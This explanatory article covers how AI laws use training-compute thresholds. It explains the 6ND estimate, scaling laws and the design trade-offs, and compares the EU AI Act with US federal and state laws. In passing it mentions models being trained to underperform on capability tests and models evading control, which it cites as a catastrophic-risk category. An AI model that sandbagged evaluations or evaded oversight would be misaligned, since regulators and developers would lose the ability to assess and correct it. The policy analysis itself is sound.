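# Design criteria for compute-scaling policies and their thresholds

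## What is a compute-scaling policy?

A compute-scaling policy is a rule that limits, or sets conditions on, the computation used to train artificial intelligence (AI) models. Governments can put such a rule into law, and companies can adopt one voluntarily. It usually works through a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which the rule applies. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, the first threshold to take effect was in US President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. President Trump revoked that order when he took office in 2025. The threshold in the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, remains law.

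Compute-scaling policies exist because developers have made AI models more capable largely by using more computation to train them, and because computation is much easier to measure than capability.

### Training compute

Today's general-purpose AI models are neural networks, which are very large collections of numbers, called parameters, arranged in layers. During training, a computer feeds examples through the network, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this a vast number of times. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of numbers that can have a fractional part. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. The number 10^25 is a one followed by 25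 zeros, and 10^26 is ten times as large.

FLOP, a count of operations, is easy to confuse with FLOP/s, the number of operations a machine performs each second. FLOP is like the distance a car has travelled, and FLOP/s is like its speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, it would perform 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week and need about a thousand years to reach 10^25, so developers run thousands of chips in parallel. Executive Order 14110 used both units. It required reporting for models trained with more than a set number of operations, and for computing clusters above a set speed, whether or not anyone had trained a model on them.

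Developers make a model in two main stages. In pre-training, the network learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, or does something similar with images and sound. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers make the model useful to people by training it further on selected examples or rewarding it for good answers. Running the finished model is called inference. One answer takes very little computation, but a popular service gives so many answers that the total can exceed all the computation used in training.

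For years, pre-training used far more computation than post-training. Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024 that fine-tuning, a common form of post-training, usually took around 1% as much computation as pre-training. That figure may no longer be reliable, because Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer. People disagree about how much of this later computation to count in the total, and laws differ too.

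### Six operations per parameter per token

Developers rarely need to count operations one at a time. The standard estimate goes back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, and one can derive it in a few lines. Text enters a language model as tokens, each a word or part of a word. For every token, the computer first runs a forward pass through the network to obtain a prediction. This takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. It then runs a backward pass to find out how each parameter contributed to the error, which takes about twice as much work, or four operations per parameter. Together that makes six, so for a model with N parameters and D training tokens:

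training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still uses the formula, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer it to companies as one way to determine how the AI Act applies to them.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, is far behind the best models of 2026, but it makes a convenient example because Meta published the necessary figures, as many developers do not. According to Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the model has 405 billion parameters and pre-training covered 15.6 trillion tokens:

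6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This agrees with the total Meta reports. It is nearly four times the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 and a little over a third of 10^26, the main threshold in the revoked US executive order. The model therefore falls under the AI Act's rule but not the order's.

One can also calculate the total from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed in FLOP/s, and the share of that peak they achieved. The last factor matters a good deal because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. For most of the Llama run, Meta used up to 16,384 chips, and with that setup each chip ran at about 400 trillion FLOP/s, or 41% of its peak. At that speed, the full cluster would need roughly 67 days of uninterrupted work to reach 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

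The 6ND estimate fits "dense" models, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token. Many developers instead build mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network, so using their total number of parameters would overestimate the compute. The formula also leaves out computation that grows with the length of the passage the model reads at once. Kaplan and colleagues considered this computation small as long as the width of the network (how many numbers represent each token inside it) is well above one twelfth of the passage length in tokens. Llama 3.1 405B has a width of 16,384, far above 683, which is one twelfth of the 8,192 tokens it read at once for most of pre-training.

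Because the formula multiplies size by data, two very different models can use similar amounts of compute. The European Commission's guidelines give the example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which takes 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another example has only 600 million parameters but 36 trillion training tokens, and takes 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Ranking these two models by compute instead of parameters reverses their order. The Commission considers it an advantage that compute represents both size and data in one number, because the law then needs one threshold instead of two.

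### Scaling laws, and why regulators took an interest

The count matters beyond engineering and accounting largely because of scaling laws. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that relates a model's loss (a measure of how badly it predicts text) to the resources used to train it. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls along a power law as compute rises, with an exponent of about 0.05, provided that the developer divides the compute sensibly between model size and data. Ten times the compute therefore lowers the loss by about 11%. This improvement is modest for so much more compute, but it was steady over many orders of magnitude.

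Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and concluded that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. They found that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, outperformed Gopher, a model four times its size, on the same compute budget. Models trained with equal compute can therefore differ in quality, even when they share the same general design.

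Scaling laws are useful to developers because they allow forecasts. Before training its 405B model, Meta trained small models with between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP. It used these and its older Llama 2 models to predict how the 405B model would score on a test of science questions. The prediction was only slightly low, even though the 405B model used almost 4,000 times as much compute as the largest of the small runs. However, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, treats scaling laws as local empirical models, whose slope can differ between experimental settings.

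Regulators looked at training compute as a way to identify models whose abilities deserve examination. If more compute generally brings lower loss, and lower loss generally brings greater ability, then the models trained with the most compute are the ones to examine. Developers can also estimate compute before training begins, when there is no finished model to test. Heim and Koessler add that large runs cost millions of dollars, so a threshold set at the right level excludes universities and small firms. It is less clear whether compute also indicates risk, and the Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy".

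### The six elements of a rule

A compute-scaling policy needs more than a threshold. Heim and Koessler list five questions for anyone drafting one: which risks to counter, which models could pose them, which metric identifies those models, what value of the metric to choose, and what to require above it. The first question is mainly about the policy's purpose, and the other four each give one of its elements. A policy meant to last also needs an enforcer and a way to change the threshold. The AI Act has all six elements.

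| Element | What it settles | The AI Act's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Object | What the rule covers: models, training runs, companies or computing clusters | General-purpose AI models |
| Metric | Which quantity counts | Cumulative training compute, in FLOP |
| Threshold | The value at which the rule begins to apply | More than 10^25 |
| Consequence | What follows from crossing it | A presumption of "systemic risk", with duties such as notification, testing and incident reporting |
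| Enforcer | Who checks and who punishes | The European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Revision | Who may change the rule, and how | The Commission, by delegated act (secondary legislation) |

The elements depend on one another. For example, a change in a policy's object can change its threshold. Executive Order 14110 set a general threshold of 10^26 operations but lowered it a thousandfold, to 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, because the concern with those models was help with biological weapons and they need far less compute.

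Some texts leave out the metric and the threshold. For example, in October 2023 the G7 countries agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for "organizations developing the most advanced AI systems", and each organisation has to judge for itself whether it is one of them. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* suggests that a compute threshold could determine which organisations the code covers. As for revision, *Article 51* of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the Act's threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient.

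### Triggers, permissions and caps

Rules differ most in the consequence of crossing the threshold. Suppose Meta were planning the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP Llama run again, under a law with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

If the threshold is a trigger, Meta may go ahead but takes on extra duties. Under the AI Act, for example, the company must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, work to reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. It can also contest the classification. If the threshold was set too low and the model turns out to be harmless, the result is some unnecessary testing and paperwork.

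A conditional permission is stricter. Under the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, a proposed American law, developers of high-compute models would have had to submit a safety plan and receive a permit before training or deployment. Where the permit comes before training, the compute figure determines whether training may start at all. A count made afterwards is of little use, so the developer has to include an estimate, such as 6ND, in the application. If the authority takes three months to reply, the developer has to find another use for a cluster of 16,384 chips in the meantime. An unnecessary refusal also does far more harm than an unnecessary test, because the public loses whatever good the model would have done.

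The word "cap" can also cover permit schemes, since they forbid crossing a threshold without permission, but an absolute cap has no application procedure. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes proposals for an upper threshold beyond which nobody may develop or deploy a model, with narrow exceptions such as a multinational consortium working on AI safety. Such a cap limits the size of the model a developer can train, whereas a trigger determines only which paperwork the developer must complete. Under an absolute cap of 10^25 FLOP, Meta could train its 405-billion-parameter model on only about 4.1 trillion tokens, roughly a quarter of what it actually used. Meta would probably do better with a smaller model. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute would train a model of about 290 billion parameters on 5.8 trillion tokens.

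Precision matters more the stricter the rule is. The Commission accepts estimates of training compute that are accurate to within 30%. That is tolerable for a trigger, because a developer close to the threshold can notify the Commission to be safe. Under a cap at 10^25 FLOP, an error of that size would be 3 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to train Gopher about five times, and every developer near the limit would have a reason to underestimate.

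Heim and Koessler argue that a crude measure should bring only light requirements and that stricter requirements should have higher thresholds. On that view, compute is well suited to triggers, but a permit or a cap needs either a much higher threshold or better evidence of danger in addition to compute. A single law can also set several thresholds. The 2024 proposal included registration and benchmark tests for models at lower levels of compute and reserved permits for those above.

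## What makes such a policy well designed?

A policy can have all six elements and still work badly. For example, there may be no way to check whether a developer has crossed the threshold, or the most dangerous models may never reach it. The eight criteria below are properties a policy should have, each with a question to test for it. They apply to laws, company commitments and proposals.

| Criterion | Test question |
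|---|---|
| Clarity | Would two readers reach the same verdict on the same facts? |
| Simplicity | Can a developer learn whether the policy applies, and what it requires, from only a few facts and provisions? |
| Flexibility | When the technology changes, does the policy stay accurate, or can someone correct it quickly? |
| Enforceability | Could an outsider discover a violation, and could an authority then stop or punish it? |
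| Tracking of risk | Are the models that the policy covers the ones most likely to cause serious harm? |
| Measurability before training | Can a developer know the verdict before the training run begins? |
| Resistance to gaming | Is it hard to escape the policy with a model that is just as dangerous? |
| Burden proportionate to means | Do the costs fall on those who can afford them? |

### Where the criteria come from

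Most of the criteria come from Heim and Koessler, who argue that training compute suits regulation because it tracks risk, is easy to measure, is hard for developers to circumvent, can be estimated before training, can be verified by outsiders, and rises with the money a developer spends. These six features describe a metric, while the criteria judge a whole policy, so the two lists do not match item by item. Ease of measurement has no row in the table because it contributes to several other criteria, mainly clarity and enforceability. Enforceability requires both a verifiable metric and somebody with the power to act on a violation.

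Heim and Koessler consider compute hard to circumvent because a developer that keeps the same algorithms cannot use less of it without getting a weaker model. By contrast, a developer might deliberately lower a model's score on a benchmark (a standardised test) while leaving its real abilities almost untouched. Heim and Koessler do not regard better algorithms as circumvention, because these are ordinary technical progress. This distinction is more useful for deciding whom to punish than for deciding whether a policy works, since a model that stays below the threshold thanks to better algorithms can be as capable as an older model above it. Algorithmic progress therefore also counts against a compute threshold when judging how well it tracks risk.

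The last criterion relies on the link between compute and money. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips for a training run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $7 million, and for 10^26 about $70 million. They called the assumed rental price optimistic, and they left out staff and earlier experiments. They also cite a finding that the computation a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles about every two years. A training run at a fixed threshold therefore becomes affordable for smaller companies over time, so a policy that meets this criterion in its first year may no longer meet it five years later.

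In comments published by the Institute for Law & AI on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) write that a threshold should set a clear, measurable and verifiable bar that correlates with the risk or benefit at issue. They judge clarity by how certainly a company can predict whether a law will affect it, and how quickly the regulator can settle any doubts. Compute thresholds do well on clarity because most models lie far from any given threshold, often by a factor of ten or more. They are less flexible because somebody has to change the number when algorithms improve, whereas a threshold based on capabilities adapts to some extent by itself. Arnold and Bernardo call updating perhaps the most important element of an AI policy, and they criticise the final draft of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, for providing almost no updating beyond an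 adjustment for inflation.

Anthony Aguirre demands more clarity than any of these writers. In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, he calls for an international prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability. He wants its limits to be hard and as unambiguous as possible, because countries would have to verify that their rivals were keeping to them. He thinks laws that prohibit something need crisp definitions, but he expects grey areas in laws that only manage a technology and relies on strong institutions to deal with them. He also concedes that compute leaves little ambiguity only once there are good rules for counting it.

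### Rules and standards

A law can state a number or describe the conduct it requires in general terms. Legal scholars call the first a rule, such as "drive no faster than 65 miles per hour", and the second a standard, such as "drive at a reasonable speed". In *Rules Versus Standards*, an economic comparison of the two, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes them by when their content is determined. Lawmakers give a rule its content before anyone acts, while a court or other adjudicator gives a standard its content afterwards.

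European law contains both numerical and vaguely worded thresholds. Under the Digital Services Act, an online platform must assess the systemic risks it poses once it has 45 million monthly users in the EU. The General Data Protection Regulation instead requires an assessment from organisations that process personal data "on a large scale". According to Heim and Koessler, it left the exact threshold to the member states, which chose different ones.

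Rules usually cost more to write, because lawmakers have to find out in advance where the line belongs. Standards cost more to use. Everyone who wants to obey a standard has to work out what it means for the case at hand, and an adjudicator has to do so again later. Which form is cheaper therefore depends on how often the law applies. Suppose a rule costs F more to write than a standard, and each application of the standard costs a more than an application of the rule. After n applications, the rule is the cheaper of the two if

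n × a > F

Suppose, using invented figures, that the rule costs $20 million more to write than the standard, but each application of the standard costs $1 million more. The rule then pays for itself after 20 applications. A speed limit reaches 20 applications within minutes, but a law about the very largest training runs might take years. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of no model officially reported to have reached 10^26 operations. With five such runs a year, the rule would take four years to pay for itself. If lawmakers had to replace the threshold every two years, at the same cost each time, the rule would never pay for itself.

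On these costs alone, a standard is preferable when there are few training runs. But this counts only the runs that the law targets, and every other developer also needs to know whether the law applies. A start-up that adapts a small model can compare its compute with 10^26 in a minute, but it might need lawyers and testers to find out whether its model is "dangerous". A law that covers five runs a year may therefore have to be applied thousands of times, nearly all of them to models it doesn't cover.

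Each mistake also matters more when training runs are few and very large. If one run could do enormous harm, a few million dollars in legal costs matter little compared with the harm from a wrong verdict. Kaplow points out that people are more likely to act as the law intends when they can cheaply find out in advance what it requires. Under a standard, a developer might learn only after training that its model was illegal. *Keep the Future Human* warns that by then there is great pressure to use such an expensive system, and that somebody may leak or steal it.

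Standards can also become clearer with use, because each decided case guides the next. But with five runs a year, few of them disputed, a court or regulator would have few decisions to build on. The developer would also know far more than the regulator about its model and the cost of making it safer, and could use that advantage in arguing what the standard required.

These considerations favour using a number to decide which models a policy covers, since thousands of developers must ask that question, and a standard to decide what the few covered developers must do, since each case differs and the companies can afford the analysis. The AI Act partly follows this structure. Its basic category, a model with "high-impact capabilities", is a standard, and a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to meet it.

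Kaplow's analysis also explains why clarity and simplicity are separate criteria. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) distinguishes how detailed a law is from when its detail is supplied. A ban on dangerous models is simple but unclear, while a ten-page annex on which operations to count is complicated but may leave no doubt about the result. Shortening a law doesn't necessarily make it clearer, and may only leave the difficult decisions to a court.

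### Why the criteria conflict

No drafter can simply maximise all eight criteria, because some improvements to a policy make it worse in another respect.

Measures that are easy to take tend to track risk less closely. A developer can count operations inside its own data centre, but the harm a model does also depends on who uses it, what they want and how well society can defend itself. Capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, fall in between. Heim and Koessler judged them by the same six features as compute and found them closer to risk but worse in most other respects. Failing to find an ability in tests hardly proves that a model lacks it. A small change in the wording of a question can greatly change the result, and testing cannot start until training has begun. Heim and Koessler would therefore use compute as a first filter and capability tests as a second.

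Simplicity conflicts with resistance to gaming, because a short rule tends to leave gaps and closing them usually takes more text. Some gaps need little or no extra text to close. The AI Act's threshold counts floating-point operations, so on a literal reading a developer could lower its total by doing part of the training in integer arithmetic, which uses only whole numbers. The American executive order named both kinds of operation, and Heim and Koessler recommend writing just "operations", which is shorter than either wording.

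Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, is harder to deal with because the small model may perform similarly with much less compute. A law that covers such models has to specify how they relate to the original. Arnold and Bernardo would let this depend on the duty. A developer could often file paperwork once for several similar models, whereas a rule against a particular use might have to extend to every distilled copy. This is sensible, but it gives the law two definitions of a covered model instead of one. Exemptions also require more definitions. Arnold and Bernardo suggest considering them for small businesses, among others, to help keep the burden proportionate. But unless the law also defines which businesses count as independent, a large company might train its model through a small subsidiary to avoid the rules.

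Flexibility makes a policy less predictable, because a regulator with the power to correct a bad threshold could also use it to make a good one worse. A company planning a cluster needs to know which law will apply when the cluster is ready. Arnold and Bernardo list this worry along with two others: an agency might extend its powers far beyond what legislators intended, or it might lack the expertise to choose a better threshold. Their remedies include reviews at fixed intervals and a clause stating the permitted aims of any revision. These reduce uncertainty but also flexibility, since an agency that must wait for a scheduled review cannot respond at once to a new training method.

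Commitment differs from predictability, and it matters most between rivals. Two countries may each be willing to limit training only if they believe the other will keep to the limit. A limit that either can easily loosen gives little assurance, even if both announce every change a year ahead. Keep the Future Human calls for hard limits that would assure each country of its rivals' compliance, yet it describes its proposed compute cap as "adjustable as appropriate". The cap probably has to be adjustable because, according to the same text, better algorithms will make a lower one necessary in time. But a procedure that can lower a cap can usually raise it too, unless the agreement makes raising it harder.

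Finally, verification conflicts with confidentiality, because the evidence that proves compliance is often useful to competitors. To check a 6ND calculation, for example, an inspector needs the number of parameters and training tokens, which many companies keep secret. Heim and Koessler suggest relying on the companies that rent out computing power, since they can confirm how much a customer used without seeing the model or its data. *Keep the Future Human* similarly proposes limiting oversight to automatic usage reports from the hardware (telemetry) and letting outsiders inspect the reporting software.

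Evidence that is less intrusive to collect generally proves less. A verifier cannot tell from chip-hours alone what share of their peak speed the chips reached, or whether they were training one model, training two or answering customers' questions. If a company owns its data centres, there is no outside provider to confirm what it reports. This trade-off is sharper for capability tests, where Heim and Koessler expect that an outside verifier would need more information about the model and might have to repeat the tests.

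### One training run under three laws

Suppose a company plans to train a dense model with 800 billion parameters on 16.7 trillion tokens. Training would take about 8 × 10^25 FLOP by the 6ND formula, and renting the chips would cost about $56 million at Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices. Nobody knows yet whether the finished model will be able to help with serious cyberattacks.

The first law consists of one sentence: "Nobody may train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP." It places almost no burden on this company, which multiplies three numbers and learns, months before training, that it may go ahead. But the law is less clear than it looks. The run is only 20% below the limit, so the 30% error that the European Commission tolerates could hide a violation. The law also leaves open whether post-training counts. The largest amount of fine-tuning compute that Heim and Koessler knew of in 2024,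 relative to pre-training, was about 14%, excluding one small robotics model. That share would bring the company's total to 9.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is within the limit. If post-training took 30%, the total would be 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP, and two careful readers could disagree about whether the company had broken the law.

Suppose a law prohibits companies from training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and has no provision for changing that limit. The model's abilities don't affect whether a company has complied. A company that stays under the limit has complied even if its model turns out to be able to break into hospital networks, and a company that trains a harmless model with 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP has committed an offence. Because the limit is fixed, the law will also permit more and more capable models as algorithms improve.

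The second law reads, "Nobody may train a model with dangerous capabilities." Unlike the first, it covers the hospital intruder whatever compute went into it, and it will also cover an equally capable model that needs half as much compute next year, without amendment. But the company cannot know whether the law forbids its model before it spends its $56 million. It can try to forecast the model's abilities, though Heim and Koessler consider such forecasts highly unreliable. Even after training, people may disagree about whether finding flaws in software is a dangerous capability or ordinary help for programmers. If they agree on a definition, the company can still choose easy tests or train the model to underperform on them. The law also applies to a student with a single chip, who must answer the same question with far less money.

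The third law has two stages. A developer that plans to use more than 10^25 FLOP, including post-training, must notify a regulator before it begins, protect the model against theft and test it for a published list of abilities. If the tests reveal any of these abilities, the developer may not release the model until the regulator accepts its safeguards. The company is at eight times the first threshold, so it knows at once that the law covers it, even with a 30% error or a dispute about post-training. The student is well below the threshold and can easily tell that the law does not apply.

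At the second stage, most of the difficulties of the second law return: testers may disagree, the company may still try to hide an ability, and the test results come only after training. But these difficulties now affect a limited number of developers, and the regulator knows about the model before it exists. Replacing the list of abilities as knowledge improves also changes less for developers than moving the threshold of a training ban would. The drawbacks are that the law is longer, the agency needs expert staff, and some testing is wasted if the model is harmless.

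The third law forbids only the release of a dangerous model, so the company can still create one. If the main danger is theft, or a model that causes harm while its developer is still training it, the regulator would need the power to refuse permission before training, when the only evidence is the compute estimate and the results of tests on earlier models. A developer that builds an equally dangerous model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP never reaches the second stage.

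## How do existing laws write their thresholds?

The European Union, South Korea, California, New York and Illinois have adopted compute thresholds, all of them as triggers. The laws differ most in how conclusive the threshold is. In the EU, crossing it creates a presumption that the developer can contest. In the three American states, the threshold is part of the definition of a covered model, so a developer can dispute only the compute count.

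### The EU AI Act

The legal test in the AI Act is whether a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Under the first paragraph of *Article 51*, these capabilities should be assessed with technical tools such as indicators and benchmarks. Training compute appears only in the second paragraph, which presumes that a model meets the test if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP.

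The definition refers to the most advanced models, so the standard it sets rises as those models improve. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP could have been among the best when the EU adopted the Act in 2024. By 2026 the same model may be far behind, but the presumption still applies to it.

Under Article 52, as adopted in 2024, the provider, meaning the company that puts the model on the market, must notify the Commission without delay, and no later than two weeks after the model meets the condition or the provider learns that it will. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B illustrates why the Act mentions both dates. At the speed Meta reported, the full cluster would have passed 10^25 FLOP about 18 days into a 67-day run. If the two weeks began only then, the Commission might not hear of the model until training was almost half over. But a company that has settled the number of parameters and tokens can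 calculate the total compute in advance, so the two weeks can begin before training starts.

With its notification, the provider may argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics, even though it meets the condition. The provider has to substantiate this claim. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, it rejects them and the model counts as one with systemic risk.

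The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, which brings the model under the Act's duties. It may do so on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel of independent experts. It must find, using the criteria in Annex XIII, that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above the threshold. The criteria include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, training compute, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results, and the number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU's market if it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users there. The provider of a designated model may ask for a reassessment no sooner than six months after the decision.

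A model can exceed 10^25 FLOP without the Commission having designated it. A company's notification or an outsider's estimate of its compute is not a Commission decision. Readers can confirm a model's status on the list of models with systemic risk, which the Act requires the Commission to publish and keep up to date while protecting trade secrets.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the EU AI Act in July 2026 but left the presumption in Article 51 at 10^25. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 marks the passages the Omnibus changed, and none are in Article 51.

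A presumption allows the Commission to release a harmless large model from the duties and to apply them to a dangerous small one. But a developer below the threshold cannot be entirely sure of staying outside the law, and the Commission needs staff who can judge claims about a model's abilities. Applying the duties to a small model is probably easier than releasing a large one. Tests can rarely prove that an ability is absent, so a provider may struggle to rebut the presumption, whereas the Commission can point to abilities that tests did find.

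### Executive Order 14110 and SB 1047

The 10^26 threshold that now appears in several laws comes from the revoked Executive Order 14110. The order required developers above that threshold to report their training plans, their protections against model theft, and their safety test results. It also set a threshold of 10^23 for biological models and one for computing clusters with a peak speed of 10^20 operations per second. Meta's Llama cluster had about a sixth of that speed.

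At the 41% of peak speed that Meta achieved, a cluster just at the cluster threshold would reach the general threshold of 10^26 operations in about four weeks. The government would therefore have known about any single cluster that could produce a covered model within a month.

The biological threshold fitted the risk better than the general threshold alone, but it also required a definition of which models it covered. It applied only to models trained primarily on biological data, so a developer might have avoided it by mixing in enough ordinary text.

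California's SB 1047, a bill that State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations if that computation cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. As *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* explains, fine-tuning a covered model with more than 3 × 10^25 operations would have created a new covered model, while a lighter modification would have created a "derivative" of the original. Before training, a developer would have had to adopt a safety protocol and ensure that it could shut the model down completely. The bill also prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

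Because a model had to meet both conditions to be covered, the cost condition would have raised the compute threshold over time without any decision by a regulator. At Heim and Koessler's rental price for 2024, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. If the computation a dollar buys doubles every two years, the same sum buys 2.9 × 10^26 in 2026 and 5.7 × 10^26 in 2028. At higher prices, the 10^26 condition would have set the threshold for longer. The cost condition would have protected small companies by exempting cheap training runs, however much compute they used. But exempt models would have become more capable over time, both because developers could use more compute and because better algorithms make each operation more productive.

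Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024 and criticised its threshold in his veto message. He argued that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards even to a large model's basic functions. He wanted adaptable regulation based on evidence of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

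The complaint about small models is an odd reason to reject the whole bill, since the veto left those models as unregulated as before. It is a better argument against relying on a compute threshold alone. The complaint about use is stronger, at least against a bill with duties this strict. A law that mostly requires disclosure does less harm when it covers a large model with harmless uses.

### California, New York and Illinois

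Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, a milder bill by the same senator. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law's text, available in the AGORA database as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), keeps the figure of 10^26 but has no shutdown requirement. In its findings, the legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risks and that more legislation may then be necessary. This partly answers Newsom's complaint about small models, although the law still doesn't cover them.

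Under SB 53, a frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", so a developer cannot avoid the threshold by switching to integer arithmetic. SB 53 defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A specialised biological model therefore falls outside SB 53 however much compute is used to train it, although the executive order would have covered it above 10^23 operations.

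SB 53 has no separate compute threshold for fine-tuning and adds the compute used in later training to that of the original run. A single threshold is easier to remember, but it is less clear than under SB 1047 whether a small firm that lightly adapts someone else's very large model becomes a frontier developer.

The duties fall on the developer and can begin before the model is finished. A company is a frontier developer once it has started training a model for which it has used, or intends to use, enough compute to cross the threshold. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model, giving facts such as its release date, supported languages and intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

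Heavier duties apply to a *large* frontier developer, one that together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. It must publish a safety framework and follow it, summarise its risk assessments in each transparency report, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. Most of this information goes to the public. *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, contrasts this with the AI Act, under which similar disclosures go directly to regulators.

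Compute and revenue determine which developers have these duties, but the content of a safety framework depends on the definition of catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. SB 53 therefore uses a rule to select the developers and something closer to a standard to set what they must do, which is the structure Kaplow's analysis favours.

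The law also includes three of the eight criteria for a good policy. When California's Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions each year, it must consider whether they are simple, whether developers can apply them before training, and whether outsiders can verify the result.

MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the version of the RAISE Act the legislature passed in June 2025 combined 10^26 operations with compute costs above $100 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December but objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and she had already agreed on changes with the legislature. She signed these amendments in March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text,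 the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats California's definitions almost word for word and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

New York's additions mostly concern scope and paperwork. The act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York until it has filed a disclosure statement about its ownership and contacts and paid its share of the administrative costs. This resembles a permit, but the act does not require an official to approve the model. One penalty clause refers to a "large frontier model", a term the act never defines. Readers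 can guess the meaning from the definitions of large developers and frontier models, but the act should define the term, especially since it replaced a law the governor thought too vague.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which also takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models. Large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement from the start, but their duties to publish a safety framework and to hire an outside auditor every year begin only in 2028.

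Illinois also sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, but its definition of a developer differs slightly from California's. It covers anyone who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model, and omits California's words about the compute a developer intends to use. A model only becomes a frontier model once its training has passed 10^26 operations, so until then a developer could argue that it has not yet initiated the training of one. California's wording prevents that argument. In plain-text copies of the Illinois act, the exponent is not raised and the threshold reads "1026", which taken literally would cover practically every foundation model ever made.

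Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as an emerging common model for the states. A developer therefore needs to do only one calculation instead of three. However, if 10^26 turns out to be a poor threshold, three legislatures may have to correct it.

The states acted partly because the federal government did not. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he complained that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass anything similar (Daily Herald). President Trump had meanwhile issued an executive order aimed at limiting state regulation of AI (Morrison Foerster, *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*).

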